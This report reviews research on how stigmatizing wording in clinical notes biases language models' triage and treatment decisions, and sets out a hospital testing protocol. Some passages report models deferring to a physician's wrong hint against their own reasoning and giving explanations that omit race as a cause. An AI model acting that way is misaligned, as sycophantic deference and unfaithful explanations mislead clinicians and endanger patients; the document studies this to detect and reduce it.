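Huang and colleagues suggest that models inherit the effect from the human writing they learn from. If patients described as "noncompliant" in notes tend to receive less treatment, a model trained to continue such text may recommend less treatment too. Models and human trainees shift in the same direction, which is consistent with this explanation, but the team didn't test it. A test would require training similar models on text with and without the association.

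The evidence that models learn associations of this kind is better for race. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which language models trained on scientific articles completed templates of clinical notes. Their completions tended to send violent Black patients to prison and violent White patients to the hospital.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, examined two small Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. They searched for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary was about a Black or a White patient, though only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best feature was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds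 and incarceration.

To see whether the feature affected the models' answers, the researchers turned it up and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up the equivalent feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

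This shows that the association exists and can change an answer, but not that it often does so in normal use, because the researchers pushed the feature beyond its ordinary level. When they switched off the race-related features in more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether to give pain medication, the models' preference for "yes" over "no" changed by less than 3%. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex cases the models' representation of race is spread out and mixed with medical concepts.

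Other work on models' internals supports this. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) could change the patient's gender in case descriptions written by the model OLMo by replacing activity in a single layer. Changing gender this way also affected the model's predictions of who was at risk of depression. Race was harder to change because the model represented it across several layers. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied three other small models and found that direct demographic cues ("AA female") and indirect ones (needing a Spanish interpreter) activated many separate units. Reversing the most relevant units changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias.

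Unlike race and gender, which these studies looked for, doubt has no clear label. A writer can express it with "claims", quotation marks or "supposedly". A model probably doesn't represent it in a single place, but nobody has checked.

### Race that the wording gives away

A model may be able to infer a patient's race from notes that never state it. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes at two hospitals, in Boston and New York, and trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or White. Given one patient of each race, the best model would correctly identify which was which about 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York. Forty-two physicians who read a sample of the Boston notes were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete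 guesses.

Many of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others were harder to justify. Words for bruised, pale or reddened skin strongly predicted that a patient was White, possibly because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. "Very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients in Boston. In one case, adding that a patient's mother was "loving and caring" changed the software's prediction from Black to White. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston figure only from 83% to 73%, so a hospital can't solve the problem by deleting a short list of words.

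Adam and colleagues then simulated training a model on such notes when the treatment decisions were biased. They took 4,028 real patients, half of them Black and half White, and randomly gave half of them an imaginary condition that needed treatment. In one version, 80% of eligible White patients received the treatment but only 70% of eligible Black patients did. A simple model trained on these decisions, using notes with race removed, recommended the treatment about 3 percentage points less often for Black patients. When the gap in the training data was 30 points, the gap in the recommendations was nearly 10. The model reproduced about a third of the bias, presumably because it couldn't infer race perfectly.

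The simulation shows that removing race from a note doesn't prevent a model from repeating racial bias. But inferred race is a poor explanation for the wording effect in paired notes. Huang and colleagues varied race and wording separately and found that race had much less influence. Wang and colleagues found that the label "Black" made models rate patients in their emergency test cases as slightly more urgent. If a model took "noncompliant" as a hint that the patient was Black and reacted the same way, it would rate the patient as more urgent, not less.

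### Reacting to the word itself

Some favorable and unfavorable descriptions shifted triage levels in the same direction, so Zhang proposes that models react to certain words without understanding them. Zhang inferred this from the model's answers, which can't show whether the model understood the descriptions.

A model's answer can leave out information that the model contains. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 400 cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers identified 45% of the hazards. But when a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity compared a random hazardous case with a random harmless one, it ranked the hazardous case higher 98% of the time.

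Some of that success may come from writing style. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognized only who wrote the text would label 92% of the hazardous cases and 73% of the harmless ones correctly, and would rank about 83% of hazardous-harmless pairs correctly. The actual result is well above that, so the classifier probably picked up some medical content too, but the result doesn't show how much of the model's apparent ability to recognize danger depended on style.

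Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model use this information by changing its internal activity. Their most successful attempt corrected 24% of the missed hazards. Finding information inside a model therefore doesn't show that the information affects its answers, and the same would be true of finding a "doubt" feature.

### Deferring to an earlier clinician

Finally, a model may treat stigmatizing wording as a colleague's judgment of the patient. "Supposedly" implies that someone who met the patient was not convinced. Such deference could also explain why a referring doctor's dismissive remark lowered the assigned urgency in the rheumatology experiment.

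Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, measured deference in 11 models by adding a line to exam questions that said a particular person endorsed a particular answer. The models tended to defer more to people of higher rank. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without the added line. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. It also became more confident in its errors.

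However, deferring to a physician can also help. The same model's accuracy rose by 38.1 points when the physician endorsed the right answer. If the physician is right with probability p, deference improves accuracy on average when 38.1p is greater than 35.6(1 − p), or when p is above about 48%. Most physicians would be right more often than that. But in a clinical note, the model usually can't distinguish an earlier opinion based on a careful examination from one based on irritation at the end of a shift.

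Mammen and colleagues also found a link between authority and writing style. They gave a model correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without naming either, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two styles. Subtracting this difference from the model's activity made it less likely to follow a misleading expert. So the model's response to a title such as "professor" seems to overlap with its response to expert-sounding prose. An opinion in confident clinical language might therefore influence the model more than the same opinion in a patient's words, though the experiment didn't test this.

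Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, traced the effect inside three small models. A physician's wrong hint made little difference in most of a model's layers, but at a late layer the probability of the correct answer collapsed and the model favored the hinted answer instead. The researchers describe this as erasing the model's knowledge, because a classifier trained to read the correct answer from the model's activity no longer found it. That description may be too strong, because on questions the model gets right without a hint, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, and the classifier may only have learned to detect the latter. In one example, the model still reasoned correctly about a patient with diabetes and then chose the option that contradicted its reasoning.

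Larger models may defer less. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the tendency to agree with users on medical questions stabilizes only once models are large enough, but that reasoning models can still reason their way to a wrong suggestion when it comes from an authority. The suggestion can also come from a patient. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' replies to patients and found that if a question assumed a diagnosis such as lymphoma, the models tended to discuss lymphoma without first asking about other symptoms. The diagnosis a model settles on may then shape how urgent it rates the case, as Wong proposes for the young women with headaches. The word "anxious" could work the same way, by suggesting a psychological cause.

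Deference doesn't appear in every task. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) reports that an anchor did not significantly sway either human experts or LLMs when they assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The exam questions also differ from clinical notes because the hint states outright which answer to choose, whereas "claims to have" only implies that the writer has doubts. Researchers could test whether a model treats the two alike by attributing the same doubting sentence to a physician, a medical student or a neighbor. If the wording effect comes from deference, it should be largest for the physician. If the model reacts to the word "claims" itself, the effect should be about the same for all three.

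## Can the effect be prevented?

Even without knowing what causes the wording effect, a hospital can try to reduce it by changing how clinicians write, finding or rewriting stigmatizing language before a model reads it, or changing how the model reaches a decision. Most research on these remedies measures outcomes other than a model's decisions, such as how well students recognize biased words. Huang and colleagues tested two remedies, longer reasoning and automatic rewriting, on a model's treatment decisions, and neither removed the effect.

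### Changing what clinicians write

Better notes would help human readers as well as models. *When Words Shape Care* describes a one-hour workshop for 69 first-year medical students, who looked for biased wording in short cases before and after it. Their scores improved significantly, including on recognizing "claims" as biased. But the students had volunteered, they received the second survey as the session ended, and nobody checked the notes they wrote later.

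Practicing clinicians also miss some stigmatizing terms. In *The Language of Care*, a survey of internal medicine departments, only 4% of faculty and 3% of residents identified all of them, although a perfect score is a demanding standard. Students may also stop using what they learned once they reach the wards. *Beyond Words* cites a workshop whose participants became more confident about writing patient-centered notes, but several found that their clinical supervisors expected something different.

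Some of the wording comes from templates. *Best Practices for Patient Centered Communication and Documentation*, a talk on Stanford's response, reports outdated language in roughly 7% of the university's heavily used note templates, which fed into more than 23,000 notes. Gogia and colleagues report that New York City's public hospitals are piloting a similar change, replacing terms such as "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in common templates and screening forms. Editing templates doesn't depend on every clinician remembering their training, but it mostly fixes routine labels and doesn't stop a doctor from typing words such as "insists" in the free text.

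### Notes drafted by AI

Many clinics now use ambient AI, software that records a visit and drafts the note from the conversation. These drafts might contain fewer expressions of doubt about the patient than notes clinicians write themselves, since few doctors say "he claims to be in pain" in front of the patient.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared AI drafts with the versions that clinicians finalized. They used 66,297 pairs of note sections from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, and searched both versions for 251 terms:

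| | No listed term in final version | Listed term in final version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed term in draft | 48,016 | 4,074 | 52,090 |
| Listed term in draft | 2,371 | 11,836 | 14,207 |
| Total | 50,387 | 15,910 | 66,297 |

The share of sections with a listed term rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% in the final versions. Clinicians added a term to 4,074 sections that had none and removed every term from 2,371.

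These percentages greatly overstate how much of the text is stigmatizing. The word "control" accounts for 35% of matches in the drafts, and many of those probably refer to medical uses such as blood pressure control. The list also matches "failure", as in heart failure, and "non-alcoholic".

Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. They added "apparently" 853 times, and it isn't among the 30 terms they removed most. They added "states" most often, 1,176 times, but it is a conventional way to report what a patient said. Harsher terms were rare, with "poor historian", "adamant" and "unreliable" added 36 times in total.

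Zhou and colleagues conclude that editing can be a net source of stigmatizing language. That seems right for expressions of doubt, but some edits may have corrected the draft. If a patient refused a test and the software left out the refusal, the clinician should add it. The study also has no notes written without AI, so it can't show whether AI drafting reduces stigmatizing language overall.

The drafts differ from the final notes in other ways that could affect a model. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* that drafts often use lay phrasing, which clinicians make more clinical. Drafts can also contain errors. Zhou and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the software's transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per note, about a fifth of which carried over into the note. Neither team tested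 whether a model would triage a patient differently if given the draft instead of the final note.

### Finding stigmatizing language automatically

A detector for stigmatizing language could warn the writer or select notes for rewriting. It has to flag stigmatizing notes without flagging neutral ones, and some models do one well at the expense of the other.

Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested two small Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes, 1,783 of which human reviewers had labeled stigmatizing. The models have 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each received a one-sentence instruction, either alone or with six labeled examples. These are the results at the least random setting:

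| Model | Examples in prompt | Stigmatizing notes caught | Neutral notes cleared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Yes | 94.1% | 47.4% | 141.5 |
| 8 billion | No | 15.2% | 98.3% | 113.5 |
| 3 billion | Yes | 28.9% | 94.2% | 123.1 |
| 3 billion | No | 2.0% | 99.7% | 101.7 |

When given examples, the larger model flagged nearly every stigmatizing note but also more than half of the neutral ones. The smaller model without examples flagged almost nothing. Without examples, the larger model flagged only 15.2% of the stigmatizing notes, so size explains only part of the difference.

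The sum in the last column shows how much of the change comes from a better ability to tell stigmatizing notes from others. A detector that flags notes at random will score about 100, however many it flags. Examples raised the larger model's sum by 28 points, so they made it better at telling the notes apart as well as more likely to call a note stigmatizing. Many of its remaining false alarms were long notes in which it mistook a neutral description of serious illness for judgment.

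Other detectors have scored much higher. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.2% accuracy from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model fine-tuned (trained further) on labeled notes. *Automated detection of stigmatizing language in Electronic Health Records (EHRs)* (Xue, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.8% from an older type of language model trained in stages, which beat GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues put 32 labeled sentences in a prompt and achieved an F1 score of 0.901, close to the 0.931 of a model trained on 3,543.

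These scores aren't directly comparable. The last column below shows what a useless detector that flags everything would score on the same kind of data:

| Study | Text judged | Share stigmatizing | Best result | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier and colleagues | Notes | 49% | 70.2% accuracy | 49% accuracy |
| Sethi and colleagues | Notes | About 50% | 97.2% accuracy | About 50% accuracy |
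| Xue and colleagues | Notes | 72.7% | 89.8% accuracy | 72.7% accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues, 32 examples | Sentences | 64.4% | F1 0.901 | F1 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues, fine-tuned | Sentences | 64.4% | F1 0.931 | F1 0.78 |

When Chen and colleagues simply asked five models whether a sentence conveyed stigmatization, the models' average F1 was 0.746, lower than if they had flagged every sentence. The average rose to 0.838 when the prompt listed five kinds of stigmatizing language and pointed out the suspicious word.

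The way researchers select the text matters too. Sethi and colleagues searched intensive care notes for stigmatizing terms about substance use and found 42,641 notes that contained at least one. They labeled 38,552 of these stigmatizing, then added 34,463 notes with none of the terms as neutral examples. By these counts, a rule that flagged every note with a listed term would be right about 95% of the time, so 97.2% is less impressive than it looks. (The team's own keyword search did far worse, perhaps because it compared single words and missed phrases.)

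A harder test used only notes that contained a listed term, such as a note describing a "junky" cough. The fine-tuned model's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for stigmatizing and neutral notes, fell from 0.970 to 0.896. When the same model was given written guidelines instead of fine-tuning, its score fell from 0.890 to 0.690. The most common terms in the data were "etoh abuse" and "alcohol abuse", so even the fine-tuned model's good score is weak evidence that it would notice "supposedly".

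The labels are uncertain. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 notes that the fine-tuned model had apparently flagged by mistake and judged 10 of them to be stigmatizing. *From Context to Care* (Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter, 2025) gives an example with no obvious keyword, in which a note says that a patient uses tobacco in cultural ceremonies and has been warned about smoking. The paper argues that this could stigmatize the practice, but a doctor might consider it ordinary advice. It also points out that communities, and people within them, disagree about which words are respectful.

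### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Even reliable labels wouldn't solve the problem of prevalence. The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common stigmatizing notes are:

Share correct = (c × p) / [c × p + w × (1 − p)]

Here, p is the share of notes that are stigmatizing, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and w is the share of neutral notes that it wrongly flags. Suppose that a detector is right 97.2% of the time on both kinds of note, so c = 0.972 and w = 0.028, and that it reads 100,000 notes:

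| Share of notes that are stigmatizing | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 48,600 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 2.5%, as in the admission notes of Himmelstein and colleagues | 2,430 | 2,730 | 47% |
| 0.72%, as in the Wisconsin notes described below | 700 | 2,780 | 20% |

In the last row, four out of five flags are wrong even though the detector is no worse than in the first.

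Sethi and colleagues saw this when they tested their model on intensive care notes from the University of Wisconsin. Its macro F1 was 0.978 on a balanced sample, but 0.759 on all 288,130 notes, of which 0.72% had the stigmatizing label. If the model still caught about 98% of the stigmatizing notes, the lower score means that slightly less than two-thirds of its flags were false alarms, a smaller share than in the invented example.

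How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a note is flagged. A clinician can dismiss an unnecessary suggestion in a second, though people tend to ignore a tool that is usually wrong. Chen and colleagues worry instead that overflagging could make clinicians hesitant and their notes vague or incomplete. If software rewrites flagged notes automatically, every false alarm changes a note that had nothing wrong with it.

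### Reasoning longer, or rewriting the note first

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the most affected model for each of their four invented patients. One was to set the model's reasoning to high or maximum. This reduced the wording effect, but treatment scores still fell as the team inserted more stigmatizing language. The benefit shrank in notes with the most stigmatizing phrases (up to 21) and almost disappeared for the patient with cirrhosis. Notes with fewer such phrases are closer to real ones.

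Step-by-step reasoning also narrowed GPT-4o-mini's racial gap in triage but did not close it. Reasoning is easy to try, but other remedies are needed as well.

In the other test, the same model first rewrote the stigmatizing note in neutral language and then made its decision from the rewritten note. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and told the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

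Huang and colleagues infer that stigmatizing language influences models even though they struggle to identify it explicitly. The detector studies support a weaker claim, that small models miss most of this language when given only a bare instruction, as in Xavier's test. Models of 8 or 9 billion parameters do much better with definitions or examples, and the rewriting prompt included definitions. It would be surprising if the much larger models in Huang's study couldn't recognize "claims" or "noncompliant" at all. They might still miss subtler phrases, or recognize a phrase and replace it badly.

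The notes themselves suggest another reason why rewriting fell short. The team's neutral notes contain facts that the stigmatizing ones lack, and a model that may not add anything can't restore them. The middle column shows what a careful rewrite could say:

| Stigmatizing note | Rewrite that adds nothing (invented) | The team's neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| "failed to schedule the endoscopy" | has not scheduled the endoscopy | "has not yet scheduled the endoscopy" |
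| "noncompliant with duloxetine because it 'doesn't work'" | stopped duloxetine because he felt it did not work | stopped because "he did not find it to be effective" |
| "no-showed for his last PCP appointment" | missed his last primary care appointment | "had difficulty getting to a recent PCP appointment" |
| "non-compliant with the knee brace" | has not worn the knee brace | "has not been able to wear the knee brace" |

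The first two rewrites match the neutral note almost exactly. In the other two, the patient still seems less willing to follow advice than in the neutral note. The stigmatizing sickle cell note mentions that the patient has to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop, but doesn't connect this with the missed appointment. The stigmatizing obesity note gives no sign that the patient was unable to wear the brace. Even a perfect rewrite could therefore leave a gap in treatment scores.

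But missing facts can't explain why rewriting did worse than reasoning, since the reasoning model read the same incomplete note. Reasoning may have done better because it also helps a model weigh the lab results and symptoms, while rewriting changes only the text. The rewrites may also have left stigmatizing phrases in place, as Huang and colleagues suspect. Clinicians could check this by reading the rewritten notes, or by rewriting the stigmatizing notes themselves under the same rules and giving those versions to the models. If treatment scores were no higher than with the models' own rewrites, poor recognition of stigmatizing phrases would be an unlikely cause.

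The team had each model clean its own input because they consider a separate filtering model largely impractical in a hospital. That may be too pessimistic. Sethi and colleagues' detector took an average of 4.8 seconds per note, which is fast enough for many uses, and it doesn't have to share the weaknesses of the model that makes the decision.

### Giving the decision more structure

A hospital could also limit how much the wording can influence a decision by separating measured findings from interpretation. For the man with flank pain, software could put the heart rate, temperature, pain score and duration into labeled fields and keep "supposedly" and "demanding" out of them. The triage model would receive only the fields, or would give a rating from them before it received the rest of the note.

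Another way is to make the model follow the triage scale step by step. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared the ESI levels that models and nurses assigned to 16,107 walk-in visits at a German emergency department. The researchers measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.747, and only a structured, stepwise prompt reached what the researchers call substantial agreement. Such prompting seemed to matter more than the model's size or design.

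Close agreement with nurses is encouraging for triage in general, but it doesn't show that a model is unaffected by wording. If nurses also take patients less seriously when a note casts doubt on them, a model could agree with the nurses and repeat their error. Answers also varied substantially in 23% of cases when the same text was run repeatedly.

No published study appears to have tested either kind of structure on matched neutral and stigmatizing notes. Stepwise prompts should help most where the rule is explicit. A heart rate of 96 is below the limit of 100 whether the patient "reports" or "claims" pain, and ordinary software can check that. But a model working through the ESI steps still has to assess whether the flank pain patient's score of 8 out of 10 is credible. The prompt could include an instruction to accept the reported score, but models don't always follow instructions. In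 the audit of children's triage, the models' answers changed despite instructions to disregard earlier visits and psychiatric history.

Structured data can also give measurements too much weight. Lab results, for example, made ChatGPT Health less cautious about diabetic ketoacidosis. A model that reads only the measured fields might be less affected by a doctor's dismissive wording, but more likely to rate a patient as low-risk because of a normal oxygen reading.

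### What a cleaned note can lose

Some stigmatizing words carry clinical information. One man described as "combative" had a head injury and later died, and an "irritable" patient with cirrhosis may be developing a brain disturbance. If software deletes such words, the next reader could miss a warning sign.

Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by prompting the model to remove only language that is both stigmatizing and clinically irrelevant. But the model has to judge relevance before anyone has made a diagnosis. In the sickle cell note, it can safely delete the detail about the girlfriend's shoes on the bed. It is harder to decide what to do with "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early." The sentence blames the patient, but a doctor can also infer from it that he may be used to high doses or may have gone without the drug. A good rewrite would be "Often takes more oxycodone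 than prescribed and runs out early." Changing "frequently" to "sometimes", as in the team's neutral note, would make the sentence gentler but less accurate.

The balance of benefit and harm depends on how many notes the software rewrites. Suppose it drops an important fact from 1% of the notes it rewrites (an invented rate). If it rewrote all 100,000 notes from the earlier example, 1,000 would lose a fact, while only the 720 stigmatizing ones needed cleaning. If it rewrote only the 3,480 that the detector flagged, about 35 would lose a fact and up to 700 would benefit. Rewriting only the flagged notes looks much better, although 28 of those 35 notes would have been neutral to begin with, and a lost fact could do more harm than a loaded word.

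Replacing "claims" with "reports", or "substance abuser" with "has a substance use disorder", poses little risk because the facts stay the same. Removing descriptions of behavior is riskier, and it seems wise to keep the original note where clinicians can see it. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care*, a 2025 study protocol, proposes a system called ENGAGE that would find and replace stigmatizing language automatically. The protocol is a plan, so it has no results yet on how often the replacements would preserve the facts.

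Suggesting changes while the clinician is still writing avoids much of this risk. The clinician can reject a bad suggestion and can add information that a later rewrite couldn't recover, such as why a patient hasn't been able to wear his knee brace. Stanford is piloting an AI tool that makes such suggestions inside its record system.

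## How should a hospital test such a system before and during use?

Published wording effects were measured with other hospitals' notes, models and prompts, so a hospital has to run a paired-wording test on its own patients' notes to find out how its own system behaves. It can do this before the system affects anyone's care. No published trial appears to have tested a system in routine use this way, so the protocol below combines methods from several experiments.

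### A protocol

1. Choose past patients with known outcomes, as Jarrett's team at UT Southwestern did. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), use outcomes that suit emergency triage: death in the hospital, admission to intensive care, and emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge. Records from neighboring hospitals help, because a patient wrongly sent home may get worse elsewhere. The sample also needs patients who stayed well, or the test can't detect overtriage.
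2. Write each case in the neutral, stigmatizing and lay registers, using only what staff knew at triage. The stigmatizing phrases should come from the hospital's own notes, with one or two per case, since real notes rarely contain seven. Add a second neutral version that merely rephrases the first. If the system reacts to that one just as strongly, it is sensitive to any rewording, not to stigma in particular.
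3. Have clinicians confirm that the facts match. Two clinicians who didn't write the notes can list the facts in each version separately, then fix or discard any pair whose lists differ. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had to replace eight of their 60 rewrites.
4. Run the exact model, prompt and settings that the hospital will use, along with any software around the model.
5. Repeat every query, for instance five times, to measure random variation. The repeats don't count as extra patients.
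6. Count harmful and helpful switches separately. For a patient who deteriorated, a move from level 1 or 2 with the neutral note to a less urgent level with the other note is harmful, and the reverse is helpful. Changes for patients who stayed well need their own count.
7. Report the results by patient group, including groups whose notes contain more stigmatizing language, such as people who are homeless.
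8. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the prompt or the note templates.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a system that shows why step 4 matters. Before assigning a triage level, a language model summarizes the triage note, selects relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines, predicts which specialty the patient needs and looks up similar past patients. A loaded word could change the result at any of these stages, and testing the model alone would miss most of these changes. If several AI agents decide together, the hospital should test their joint decision, since discussion between agents did not remove the racial gap that Wang and colleagues found.

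Wong and Wong also used a good method for choosing patients. They picked one random day from each month of 2023 and 20 cases from each day, so that no season dominated. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. Its accuracy still varied slightly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They compared two AI systems with nurses but did not vary the wording of the notes.

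Most of the work is writing and checking the notes, which the hospital can reuse. With 390 patients, two versions of each note and five runs per version, the test takes 3,900 queries. At about a minute each, the speed of the Hong Kong system on an ordinary desktop computer, that is 65 hours of unattended running. The hospital should keep the notes private to keep them out of a future model's training data. It should also decide in advance what result would stop the launch, because staff may be tempted to excuse a bad result after seeing it.

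A system that passes can then rate real patients for a few weeks without showing staff the ratings. This can reveal problems that the prepared notes don't contain, such as copied text or missing vital signs.

### How many patients does the test need?

The standard analysis for this kind of data is McNemar's test. It excludes patients whose result stayed the same and checks whether harmful switches outnumber helpful ones by more than chance would explain. If wording had no effect, each switch would be equally likely to be harmful or helpful.

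The number of patients needed depends on both kinds of switch. Let h be the share of patients with a harmful switch and g the share with a helpful one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

n = [1.96 × √(h + g) + 0.84 × √(h + g − (h − g)²)]² / (h − g)²

Suppose that stigmatizing wording causes harmful switches in 6% of patients and helpful ones in 2%. Then h + g = 0.08 and h − g = 0.04, so:

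n = [1.96 × √0.08 + 0.84 × √0.0784]² / 0.0016 ≈ 390

Each of the 390 patients contributes one pair of notes. The hospital would expect about 23 harmful switches and 8 helpful ones, and McNemar's statistic would be (23 − 8)² / (23 + 8) = 7.3, which corresponds to p = 0.007. Other rates require very different numbers:

| Harmful switches | Helpful switches | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3% | 260 |
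| 6% | 2% | 390 |
| 3% | 1% | 780 |
| 6% | 4% | 1,960 |

The test in the last row requires five times as many patients as the 6% and 2% case, although the rate of harmful switches is the same, because the extra helpful switches make the difference harder to detect.

All 390 must be patients who deteriorated, since only they can have a harmful switch as defined above. If 2% of emergency visits end in deterioration (an invented rate), the hospital has to search about 19,500 visits to find them. Princess Margaret Hospital, the source of Wong and Wong's cases, had 110,812 visits in 2024, so it would have to search roughly two months of records. A smaller hospital might have to go back several years or share a test with other hospitals that use the same system.

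Testing several kinds of wording requires even more patients. A hospital that tests doubt, blame, maligning and lay language separately has four chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by four keeps the overall risk at about 5% but raises the requirement from 390 patients to about 555. The same patients can be used in all four tests. To get a reliable answer for one patient group, however, the hospital needs several hundred patients from that group, which usually means selecting more of them than a random sample would contain.

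A nonsignificant result doesn't prove the system is safe. If a test of 390 patients finds 8 harmful and 8 helpful switches, the estimated net effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points. Even if the hospital finds no harmful switches, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%.

### Why an unchanged average can hide harm

McNemar's test can only detect an imbalance between the numbers of results that switch in each direction. If rewording the notes switches 10% of patients' results in each direction, one patient in five gets a different result, but the system's accuracy stays the same and the test doesn't detect the change, however many patients it includes.

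The harm may also fall on one group. In this invented example, 1,000 patients who deteriorated include 200 who are homeless:

| Patients | Harmful switches | Helpful switches | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless (200) | 30 | 4 | −13 points |
| Others (800) | 10 | 36 | +3.25 points |
| All (1,000) | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A hospital that looked only at the last row would conclude that wording doesn't matter. For homeless patients, the system has become much worse.

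Switches also differ in how much harm they do. Moving a patient with a broken wrist up by ten minutes doesn't make up for sending a patient with a brain hemorrhage to the back of the line. Wong and Wong therefore used a harm index that weights some errors more than others. Their AI system scored 13.7 per 100 patients, compared with 19.5 for the nurses and 20.3 for the same model without the guidelines and past cases. Such an index is better than plain accuracy, but it also sums over all patients, so a hospital would still have to calculate it for each group.

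### Can a clinician catch the error?

Most hospitals plan to have a nurse or doctor review what the system recommends. How well this works depends on whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the model.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who will deteriorate and whose notes cast doubt on them, the model underrates the risk for 100, and a nurse working alone would also underrate it for 100. If their errors are unrelated, the nurse will miss about 10 of the model's 100 errors when she reviews its ratings and catch the other 90. But if the same phrase misleads both, she might miss 60. The review would then let through six times as many errors, even though neither has become less accurate. Some overlap is likely, because stigmatizing charts also swayed trainees.

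The model's recommendation can also influence the reviewer. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. A person may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA considers the problem worse in urgent situations, which leave little time to think about other information.

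Triage nurses have a great advantage because they can see the patient. A nurse who watches the man with flank pain double over has evidence of his pain, even if the note says "supposedly". A clinician who sorts referral letters or portal messages usually has only the text. Reviewing the model's summary instead of the original note is an even weaker check, since the summary may have left something out.

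A hospital can make the review more independent by having the nurse assess the patient and record a triage level before she sees the model's answer or older notes. It could also have the software rate a neutral rewrite of each note and alert the nurse when the two ratings differ. Automatic rewriting is unreliable, but a bad rewrite would do less damage here because it would only prompt the nurse to check again. Nobody appears to have tested this.

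The model's written explanations are a less useful safeguard. An explanation for a low rating might cite normal vital signs and not mention the word "claims", just as the explanations in Wang and colleagues' study didn't mention race.

Research on how much human judgment adds to a model's predictions is limited. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals, in which more than 500 nurses and a machine learning model both predicted who would need admission. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't significantly improve accuracy. But admission is a common outcome that depends heavily on age and illness, and nurses who add little to those predictions could still catch a rare and dangerous mistake.

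### What happened when nurses used AI triage

The largest body of evidence from routine use comes from three emergency departments in one US health system. Andrew Taylor and colleagues compared visits before and after the departments introduced an AI triage tool between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin and colleagues, including Taylor, later used the same data for an economic analysis.

The tool predicts a patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and converts these risks into a recommended level from 1 to 5. It shows the nurse the level within seconds, together with the main reasons for it, and the nurse can choose a different one. The table shows how the levels that nurses assigned changed:

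| Level | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

More patients could therefore use the fast track for minor problems. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

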